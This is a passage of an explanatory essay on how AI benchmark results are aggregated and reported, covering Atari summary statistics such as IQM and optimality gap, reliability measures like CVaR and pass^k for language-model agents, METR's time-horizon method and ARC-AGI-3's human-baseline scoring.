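Agent57's 5th percentile of 116.67% is higher than any agent can score in Skiing, so its Skiing score must be below that figure. The count of 57 out of 57, not the percentile, shows that Agent57 beat the human in every game.

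For the "57 of 57" count, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged each game's scores over six training runs and reported the highest average reached during training. An agent that passed the human score and later got worse would still count as above human. They also trained a separate network for each game, so the count shows that the learning method works on every game. PopArt's 110.7% comes from a single network that plays all of them.

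Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, introduced a more efficient successor to Agent57 called MEME. It passed the human score in all 57 games after 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. They also compared three agents after only 200 million frames (Muesli is another DeepMind agent):

| Agent | Median | Games above human | 5th percentile |
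|---|---|---|---|
| MEME | 848% | 54 | 100% |
| Muesli | 1,077% | 52 | 15% |
| MuZero | 1,006% | 49 | 28% |

Each column ranks the three agents in a different order. Muesli is first by median, second by games above human and last by 5th percentile. Even the two statistics meant to reveal failures rank Muesli and MuZero in opposite orders.

### Why the IQM became popular

Much of the current practice comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), which is mainly about the effect of chance on reported scores. Two training runs of the same program on the same game can end with very different scores, and modern benchmarks take so much computation that researchers often train only a few runs per game. Most papers nevertheless reported a single mean or median without indicating how much it might change if someone repeated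 the experiment.

Agarwal and colleagues trained several agents 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari100k, a benchmark that limits an agent to about two hours of play. They drew small samples from those runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have reported. For an agent called SPR, the expected median from three runs per game differed from the 100-run figure by about 5 percentage points, while the interquartile mean (IQM) differed by about 0.6 points.

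The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. This removes the huge scores that dominate the mean, and averaging half of the results partly cancels out chance differences between runs. The median is less stable because it depends on only one or two games in the middle of the list. In Atari100k papers, the quarters usually consist of runs rather than games. *JEDI* (2026), for example, defines its IQM as the mean of the middle 50% of scores across all combinations of game and run.

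Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the IQM with a *confidence interval*, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is. They calculate it with a method called the stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the researchers trained, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the IQM of this new collection of runs.
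3. Repeat the process thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With five runs per game, the interval for one Atari100k agent's estimated advantage in median score over another ran from 1 to 21 percentage points. A paper that reported only the middle of that range would have greatly overstated its certainty.

A confidence interval does not show how much an agent's results vary. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such intervals shrink towards zero width as researchers add runs, even if the runs remain just as scattered. If someone trained agent C a thousand times and got the same scores each time, the interval around its IQM would have zero width at 150%, but the agent would still fail one task.

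Trimming can remove many failures. With 26 games and five runs per game, there are 130 results, and the IQM drops the lowest 32. If an agent scored zero in every run of six games, all 30 zeros would be dropped. Doing well in those games would still raise the IQM, because other results would then fall into the bottom quarter. But scores just below the middle half would give the same IQM as zeros.

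### Optimality gap and performance profile

Agarwal and colleagues also propose two statistics that retain more information about low scores. The *optimality gap* is the average amount by which an agent falls short of a target, usually the human score:

**Optimality gap = 100% − average of min(100%, normalized score)**

A lower gap is better. With the target at 100%, the gap is 100% minus the capped mean, so agent A has a gap of 40%, B has 0% and C has 5%. The gap therefore has the same weakness as the capped mean.

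A *performance profile* shows the whole *score distribution*, meaning how the scores spread out from lowest to highest. It is a curve that gives, for each possible score τ, the fraction of results above τ:

**Profile(τ) = number of results above τ / total number of results**

Agent A's curve starts at 60%, drops to 40% at a score of 200% and reaches zero at 500%. B's stays at 100% until a score of 150% and then drops to zero. C's curve is the same as B's but starts at 95%. A reader who knows what to look for can spot C's failure at the left edge of the plot.

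Most of the other statistics are features of this curve. The median is the score at which the curve crosses 50%, and the threshold count is its height at 100%. If no score is negative, the area under the whole curve is the mean, which for A is 0.6 × 200% + 0.4 × 300% = 240%. The area under the curve up to a score of 100% is the capped mean, and the area above the curve over the same range is the optimality gap. Because each statistic captures only one feature of the curve, they can rank the same agents very differently.

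However, the profile doesn't identify which results are zero, only that 5% of them are. If it pools several runs per task, it also doesn't show whether the zeros are concentrated in one task or spread across many. Suppose two agents each have 20 runs on each of 20 tasks. One fails the same task in all 20 runs, and the other fails every task once. Zeros make up 5% of the results for both, and their curves can be identical, although the first agent can't do one of the tasks and the second is slightly unreliable at all of them.

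### Human-level scores on Atari100k

These choices matter in current work on *world-model agents*, which learn a simulation of each game and practise inside it. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, which simulates each game with the same kind of model that produces AI images. The abstract reports DIAMOND's mean score on Atari100k, 146%, as a new best for agents trained entirely inside a world model. DIAMOND's IQM is 64%, and it beats the human in 11 of the 26 games.

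Here are some of DIAMOND's results, put through the usual formula, next to those that the same paper lists for the older agent DreamerV3:

| Game | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 649% | 723% |
| Breakout | 102% | 454% |
| Crazy Climber | 345% | 353% |
| Freeway | 0% | 113% |
| Battle Zone | 28% | 7% |
| Frostbite | 20% | 5% |
| Bank Heist | 86% | 0.7% |

DreamerV3 failed completely in Freeway but played Bank Heist at nearly human level. DIAMOND fixed the Freeway failure, but its Bank Heist score was close to that of random play. Of the first 15 games in alphabetical order, DIAMOND beats the human in six and scores below 16% in eight. Few of its scores are close to the mean of 146% or the IQM.

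Later agents have summary scores close to 100%. *Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined several known improvements in one world-model agent, much as Rainbow did for DQN. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) introduced the ITC agent and compared it with Simulus, DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, another world-model agent. The last column below estimates each agent's average in the games where it did not beat the human, using the same arithmetic as the comparison of NGU and MuZero. These estimates are not in the paper.

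| Agent | Median | IQM | Optimality gap | Games above human | Average in the other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 48.5% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 9 of 26 | about 22% |
| STORM | 42.5% | 56.1% | 47.2% | 9 of 26 | about 28% |
| DIAMOND | 37.3% | 64.1% | 48.0% | 11 of 26 | about 17% |
| Simulus | 98.2% | 99.0% | 41.2% | 13 of 26 | about 18% |
| ITC | 97.8% | 109.2% | 37.6% | 13 of 26 | about 25% |

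(The paper counts nine games for DreamerV3, whereas the DreamerV3 results discussed in the previous section give seven, so the two evidently use different sets of scores.)

Among the first three agents, DreamerV3 has the best median, DIAMOND has the best IQM, and STORM has the smallest optimality gap. Anyone introducing one of these agents could have chosen a respectable statistic on which it came first.

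Simulus's median and IQM are both almost exactly human-level, but it failed to beat the human in half of the games and averaged only about 18% in those. In Alien it scored 687.2, or 7% of human level. ITC also falls short of the human in 13 games, despite an IQM above 100%.

The estimates in the last column assume that each optimality gap was computed from one average score per game. If it was computed from separate runs, the true averages are somewhat higher, because part of the gap then comes from bad runs in games the agent usually wins. This correction is unlikely to raise the 18% close to human level.

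An agent that wins half of its games narrowly, or loses a few narrowly, will almost always have a median near 100%. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th scores. Simulus beat the human in 13 games, so its median is the midpoint between its weakest win and its best loss. The size of its other 12 losses doesn't affect the median.

Some papers, such as *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens* (2024), rely on the median because outliers affect it less. That is a good reason to prefer it to the mean when the outlier is a score of 700% in Boxing. But a complete failure is also an outlier, and the median is equally insensitive to it.

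Customary labels such as "superhuman" add to the confusion. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) uses that label for any normalized score above 100%. Even where it fits a single game, it doesn't carry over to a median or IQM, because an agent can have an IQM of 100% without playing any game at human level.

### What the IQM was designed to do

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the IQM to help researchers decide, from a handful of noisy runs, whether one learning method is better than another. For that purpose, stability matters more than catching every failure, because a researcher who chose between two methods by their worst result might just be picking the one with luckier runs.

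The results from Kapturowski and colleagues only partly support the worry that statistics about the worst games are too noisy. At 200 million frames, the 95% interval for MEME's 5th percentile runs from 89% to 108%, and the median's runs from 829% to 895%. Relative to its size, the 5th percentile's interval is more than twice as wide as the median's, and it extends both below and above human level. At one billion frames, the median is the less certain of the two, with an interval of 1,085% to 1,325%, compared with 119% to 120% for the 5th percentile.

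Agarwal and colleagues also state that no single metric, including the IQM, would be enough for evaluating progress, and they suggest others for people who care about the hardest tasks. One is the average of the lowest quarter of the runs. For agent A it is 0%, which exposes the problem. For C it is 120%, because four scores of 150% offset the zero.

The defense works for papers that use the IQM to compare methods and also print the individual scores. Alonso and colleagues do this, with a table of all 26 games, confidence intervals and performance profiles, so readers can see what happened in Bank Heist. The defense does not work for a claim that an agent is competent across a suite, because readers can't check that claim without the score for each game. A table of 26 or even 57 scores fits on one page.

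## Failures hidden inside a single task

A report that prints every game's score can still hide failures, because each score is itself an average. An agent that ties every game of Pong averages 0 points, or 59% on the usual scale, and so does an agent that wins half its games 21–0 and loses the other half 0–21. The difference matters to anyone who needs the agent to win a particular game, but the average doesn't show it.

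Most published scores are averages over many episodes, and often over several training runs. Each run starts from a different *random seed*, a number that determines the program's random choices, such as its network's starting values.

### Measuring the worst results

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates three kinds of variation: within a training run, between runs, and between episodes after training. For each kind, it measures how widely the results spread and how bad the worst ones are.

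Their measure of spread is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the worst results they use the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the average of the worst fraction α of the results:

**CVaR(α) = average of all results at or below the α-quantile**

Suppose someone trains an agent 20 times. Sixteen runs reach 110% of human level, and four learn nothing and stay at 0%. The mean is 88%, and the median and IQM are both 110%. The interquartile range is zero, just as it would be if all 20 runs had reached 110%. The CVaR with α at 20% reveals the failures because it averages only the worst four runs, which gives 0%.

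Real results can look like this. Chan and colleagues note that scores during training often bunch near the starting level and near the final one.

"Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" compared five algorithms, each trained 30 times on each of several MuJoCo tasks. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, but both ranked relatively poorly for consistency between episodes after training. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had higher median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. These are rankings, so they don't show whether the differences are large enough to matter. The Atari data had only five runs per game, so the worst fifth of runs is a single run.

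Researchers still use these measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to programs that defend computer networks, where the average may matter less than the worst case.

### Best runs and best checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the agent saved during training. Chan and colleagues point out that when performance swings up and down, developers have to save and test many checkpoints to find the best one. Reporting only peak performance, as in Agent57's count of 57 games, hides any later decline.

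The peak is also partly luck. Suppose an agent's true level stays at 100% throughout training, and chance moves each test result by about 20 points. The best of 50 checkpoints would then score about 145% on average. If the developers tested that checkpoint again on new episodes, it would average 100%.

Picking the best seed has the same effect. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of five will on average be about 23 points above the mean. Someone who will only use the one successful agent can reasonably ignore the failed runs, provided they test that agent again, but a claim about how well the training method works should account for them.

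A group's score can also hide weak individual networks. *The Curse of Diversity* trained groups of ten networks that shared their experience and chose moves by majority vote. In most Atari games, the individual networks played worse than a single network trained alone. Earlier papers often reported only the group's score, which hid this weakness.

### Small changes to a familiar game

Running more episodes of an unchanged game can't reveal a weakness that appears only when the game changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested for such weaknesses by making small changes to Atari games. Most of these changes should make the games easier or leave their difficulty the same.

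The games' source code is not public, so Blüml and co-authors altered the games by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory during play. In Pong, the built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so an agent can learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In the altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that tracks the ball should play at least as well as before.

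The researchers tested DQN, three of its descendants (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO and IMPALA, all of which learn from the screen image. They also tested "object-centric" agents, which receive information about the objects on the screen. All the agents had trained only on the original games and could not learn during the test. The tests covered 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes per version and sticky actions on.

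The study's human beginners, whose scores on 15 original games appeared earlier, then played an altered version of the same game for another 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, the analysis includes 128. Here are some of the scores before and after the change:

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | Human beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
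| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts made harmless | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Boxing | Player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

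People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that learn from the screen, but it still lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games. The most robust object-centric agents, which choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of their scores in nine games.

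To measure the change, the study subtracts the score of random play from each result:

**Performance change = [(altered score − random score in the altered game) − (original score − random score in the original)] / (original score − random score in the original)**

In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. PPO's lead over random play shrinks by 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6, while the beginners' lead grows by 55%, from 5.4 points to 8.4.

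IMPALA's IQM on the altered games is still above human level despite its losses, partly because the study averages all the variations of a game before it combines the games. In Boxing, IMPALA scores −3 when its player is red and 94 when the two boxers swap starting positions. On the usual human scale, these scores are −26% and 783%. They average 378%, so Boxing counts as superhuman even though a change of colour made the agent lose. The IQM then drops the games with the lowest results.

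The comparison with people has weaknesses. The human players all played the altered game last, so some of their improvement may come from practice, and they could keep learning during those 15 minutes while the agents could not. Beginners also started from low scores, which makes large percentage gains easier. In Pong, PPO's drop to −15 still left it at the beginners' level in the original game.

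Some changes also affect how many points are available. In the altered version of Asterix, the score for random play rises from 219 to 2,063 and IMPALA's score rises from 3,543 to 240,218, so raw scores in the two versions are not comparable.

These objections don't explain the Boxing result. The new colour doesn't change the rules or the available points, yet PPO drops from a near-perfect score of 99 to playing slightly worse than its opponent. The 99 was accurate for the original game, but it was weak evidence of general ability at Boxing.

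### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

Language-model agents, which use tools such as databases and web browsers to carry out tasks, also get different results when they repeat a task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares this variation with the problem of random seeds in reinforcement learning and reports 52 runs of each setup on one coding task.

With repeated attempts, there are two very different ways to count success. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent:

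**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

**pass^k = p^k**

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds) of 1 − 0.2^5 ≈ 99.97% and a pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) of 0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

Pass@k suits tasks such as programming when automated tests can pick out a working answer. It also matters for dangerous tasks, where one success may be enough to cause harm. Pass^k suits customer service, since a later success doesn't help a customer whose booking the agent cancelled by mistake.

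Yao and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an item or change a flight. The agent passes if it leaves the shop's or airline's database in the correct state and gives the customer the information they need.

To estimate the two measures, they run each task n times and count the c successes. For pass^k, they calculate the chance that k of those n attempts, picked at random, are all successes:

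**pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

**pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A task with eight successes in ten attempts has a pass^5 of C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 56/252, or 22%. This is lower than 0.8^5 because picking a success lowers the share of successes among the remaining attempts. The estimate is correct on average over repeated experiments, whereas raising the observed success rate to the fifth power tends to overestimate pass^5.

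The independence assumption can badly mislead when someone applies it to a whole benchmark. Here are two imaginary agents with the same average:

| Agent | Average | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of success on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Real agents fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If each attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have passed only about 2% of the tasks all eight times. GPT-4o was much more consistent than that, but its success rate still fell by more than half when it had to pass every attempt.

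### How consistent current agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks. They measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task counts as 1 if all five attempts succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do.

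Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A task that an agent always fails also scores 1 for consistency, so an agent that failed every task every time would get a perfect score. Consistency should therefore be reported alongside the success rate.

Other recent tests give direct counts. *ORAgentBench* (2026) sets planning and optimization problems, *AgentLens* (2026) tests coding agents, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reruns tasks from existing evaluations:

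| Source | Model | Attempts per task | Passed at least once | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 47 of 107 (44%) | 14 of 107 (13%) |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 5 | 31 of 32 (97%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | Sonnet | 5 | 24 of 87 (28%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |

In each case, the agent succeeded on every attempt for at most half of the tasks it had solved at least once. The tests differ in difficulty and number of attempts, so readers can't use the table to rank the models.

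The Sonnet figures also show that its successes were spread unevenly across tasks. Sonnet passed 19.3% of individual attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of passing, Sonnet would have passed about 66% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and almost none of them all five times.

In the same test, GLM-5.1's overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100 over the five runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.94, although half of the 32 test cases passed on some runs and failed on others. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in program optimization. An agent's overall score varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while its result on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. Gains on some tasks cancel losses on others, so a steady overall score does not mean the agent is reliable.

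Reporting only the best attempt hides how much an agent's scores vary between runs. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Its best score equalled Claude Opus's. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found a gap of up to 19.4 points between an agent's best-of-four and average-of-four scores on a set of software tasks.

Some current agents are much steadier. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 desktop-computer tasks, using a fast connection between the agent and the computer. Three runs scored exactly 91.62%, and the others scored 89.62% and 87.62%. One full task is worth two points, so Astra probably failed nearly the same tasks every time. A user can work around such failures by giving those tasks to someone else, which is much harder when different tasks fail on each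 run.

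## Human baselines for language-model agents

Atari researchers mostly reuse human scores that are more than a decade old. The developers of several tests for language-model agents have instead recruited and paid programmers, researchers or game players, and have published much more about them. But they still have to decide whose performance to use as the reference, what rules everyone follows and how to combine the results.

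### RE-Bench

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench in 2024. It consists of seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics processor. Everyone who attempts a task receives a working but weak starting solution, which scores 0. A strong solution that METR had ready in advance scores 1:

**RE-Bench score = (new result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)**

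This is the human-normalized formula with the starting code in place of random play and the reference code in place of the human player. Suppose the starting code takes 300 seconds to run and the reference code takes 100. An agent that gets the time down to 200 seconds scores (200 − 300) / (100 − 300) = 0.5.

METR also had 61 human experts make a total of 71 eight-hour attempts. It recruited the experts from its staff's professional contacts, its job applicants and graduate students. About 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. An agent that scores 1 has therefore beaten roughly three quarters of the expert attempts. If METR had set 100% at the average expert's result, every agent's percentage would be higher.

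How the agents compared with human experts depended heavily on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The experts needed time to read the code and plan, while the agents made quick early gains and then mostly stalled.

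METR reached 32 hours by adding up four separate eight-hour attempts, and the human score is the best result among them. This is closer to a small team of experts working separately than to one expert working for four days.

Ratios such as "four times" also depend on where zero is. If the agents score 0.4 after two hours and the experts score 0.1, the agents' score is four times the experts'. With a weaker starting solution, both might have gained 0.2 more on the same scale, for scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The agents would still lead by 0.3, but their score would be only twice the experts'.

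### How METR turns human time into a scale

METR later used the RE-Bench tasks in a measure that has no 100% mark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) expresses an agent's ability as a *50% time horizon*, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon describes how hard a task is for a person. When the agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

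METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and methods, describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people to complete each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.
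3. It runs the agent six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form, where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

**Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^b)**

METR bases its scale on the completion times of professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. However, they had never seen the projects before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

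In a January note for METR (2026), one of the 2025 paper's main authors conceded that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people used for the baselines. If these engineers took half as long on every task, every task length and every agent's horizon would halve. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then have a 6-hour horizon, even though its abilities had not changed.

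### Failed human attempts

METR calculates task lengths without the failed human attempts, in which people gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the three successful times is two hours. Counting the fourth person's eight hours as a finishing time would raise the mean to about 2 hours 50 minutes, which is still too short because that person hadn't finished.

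METR excludes failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. According to the note, treating an eight-hour failure as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours would increase the estimated task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's choice therefore makes the agents look somewhat weaker.

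The choice of average matters a little less. METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make the average task about 25% longer.

The largest effect in the reanalysis comes from differences between people. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between individuals would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The *doubling time*, the time it takes the longest horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version, as expected, since multiplying all the task lengths by the same number moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

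ErnestScribbler could not test one exception. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the slope could be wrong too. The January note raises a similar concern. Most of the longer tasks have no human times, so if METR's estimates for them are systematically off, its measure of how much progress sped up in 2025 is off too.

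### Current horizons and their error bars

METR's figures have risen quickly, and they have become much less certain:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives two reasons for the wide interval on Opus 4.6. First, METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take humans. Second, the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so the results gave little evidence of its upper limit. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy," according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

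The analysis can also change the results. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its curve-fitting cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models.

METR updated its task collection in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new figures, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months.

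At the newer pace, the choice of people has only a modest effect on forecasts. If METR's professionals took 2.3 times as long as the right experts would have, each milestone should come a little over four months later than METR's trend suggests, because a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings.

### The 80% horizon

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026 that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. If both numbers come from the same curve, b is 2/3:

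1.5 hours = 12 hours × 4^(−1/b), so 4^(1/b) = 8 and b = 2/3

Extending this curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about 44 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, and my extrapolation is no substitute for one. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

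The 80% horizon is read from a fitted curve, not measured separately. The curve has only two parameters, so results on very long tasks affect its whole shape. An agent that improves on tasks it usually fails can therefore get a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at short tasks.

Much of a wide gap between the two horizons comes from differences between tasks, rather than from unreliability on any given task. METR examined GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, a pattern that the horizon alone doesn't show.

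*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a simpler explanation for why success drops as tasks get longer. It assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. In that model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 3.9 hours for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The reported 80% horizon is well below that, at 1.5 hours.

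### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a curve that could bend. They found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks and rises steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

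METR had already said a flexible curve would be the better method. Its most persuasive reason for not using one was that it had too few tasks. It also wanted a method people could easily understand, and it had to repeat the fit about 300,000 times to get its error bars.

The relation between human time and model performance also varies by kind of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. *BRIDGE* (2026) raises the practical objection that every new benchmark needs its own study of how long people take, and proposes predicting human times from the models' results instead. That would save money, but a scale built from the models' results is a weaker check on how those models compare with people.

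"Human-level" has no clear meaning on METR's scale. Because METR keeps only successful human attempts, the scale doesn't show how often experts would complete a 12-hour task. An agent with a 12-hour horizon is as reliable as experts if half of them would fail such a task, but far less reliable if nearly all of them would succeed. To settle this, METR would have to publish human success rates at each task length, corrected for the failures it considers irrelevant.

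The tasks also have answers that a program can check. For the November update, METR added work that calls for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results there. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon on software tasks evidently doesn't extend to all kinds of work.

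### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to the Atari tests. It has 135 small, abstract games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation. For each level that the agent completes:

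**Level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15**

An agent that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An agent that needs 9 would score 123%, but scores are capped at 115%. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. An agent that completes only the first four of five levels can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 = 67%. The total score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

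This protects against one of the problems with Atari averages. An agent can't reach 100% in a game without completing every level, so a perfect total rules out complete failures. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* goes further and says that 100% means the agent was at least as efficient as the median human on every level. The 115% cap makes that slightly wrong. In a five-level game, an agent with 115% on the first four levels needs only 70% on the last one:

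(10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.70) / 15 = 100%

It could therefore use about 20% more actions than the human on the hardest level and still get full marks.

### The human behind ARC-AGI-3's 100%

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, and the researchers didn't tell them that the games were a test for AI.

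At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to the news site The Decoder. ARC Prize later changed it to the median player on each level, because a lucky choice early in a level could give one person an action count that nobody else could match. At the same time, it raised the cap from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

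That small effect is little reassurance, because the leading models were scoring below 1% in March, so there was little to multiply. For a capable agent, the change is large. If the second-best player took 8 actions, the median player 10 and the agent 20, switching the baseline from the second-best player to the median player raises the agent's level score from 16% to 25%.

The "median human" is also better than the name suggests, because only people who complete a level count towards its median. ARC Prize published a table of results for 25 of the games, which shows 145 solutions in 342 attempts in total (42%). In 15 of those games, fewer than half of the players finished.

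The game sp80 is an extreme case. It has six levels, and only 2 of the 12 players completed them all. The middle players completed two levels, so they could score at most (1 + 2) / 21 = 14%, however efficiently they played. The reference for the last level is the slower of the two people who completed it. An agent that scores 100% on sp80 has done far better than a typical participant.

On a discussion forum, momom2 called the launch claim that people solve 100% and AI less than 1% "basically p-hacking", because the scoring makes people look good by definition, penalizes performance below human level and hides performance above it. "P-hacking" usually means trying many analyses until one gives a significant result, and I don't think that happened here. The rest of the complaint is mostly fair. ARC Prize's own claim is narrower than the slogan. It is that at least two people, and typically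 five or more, beat each game. ARC Prize defends the cap as a way to stop one outstanding level from dominating a game's score. Neither point establishes what an average person would score, though anyone can work this out for the 25 games from the published replays.

### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

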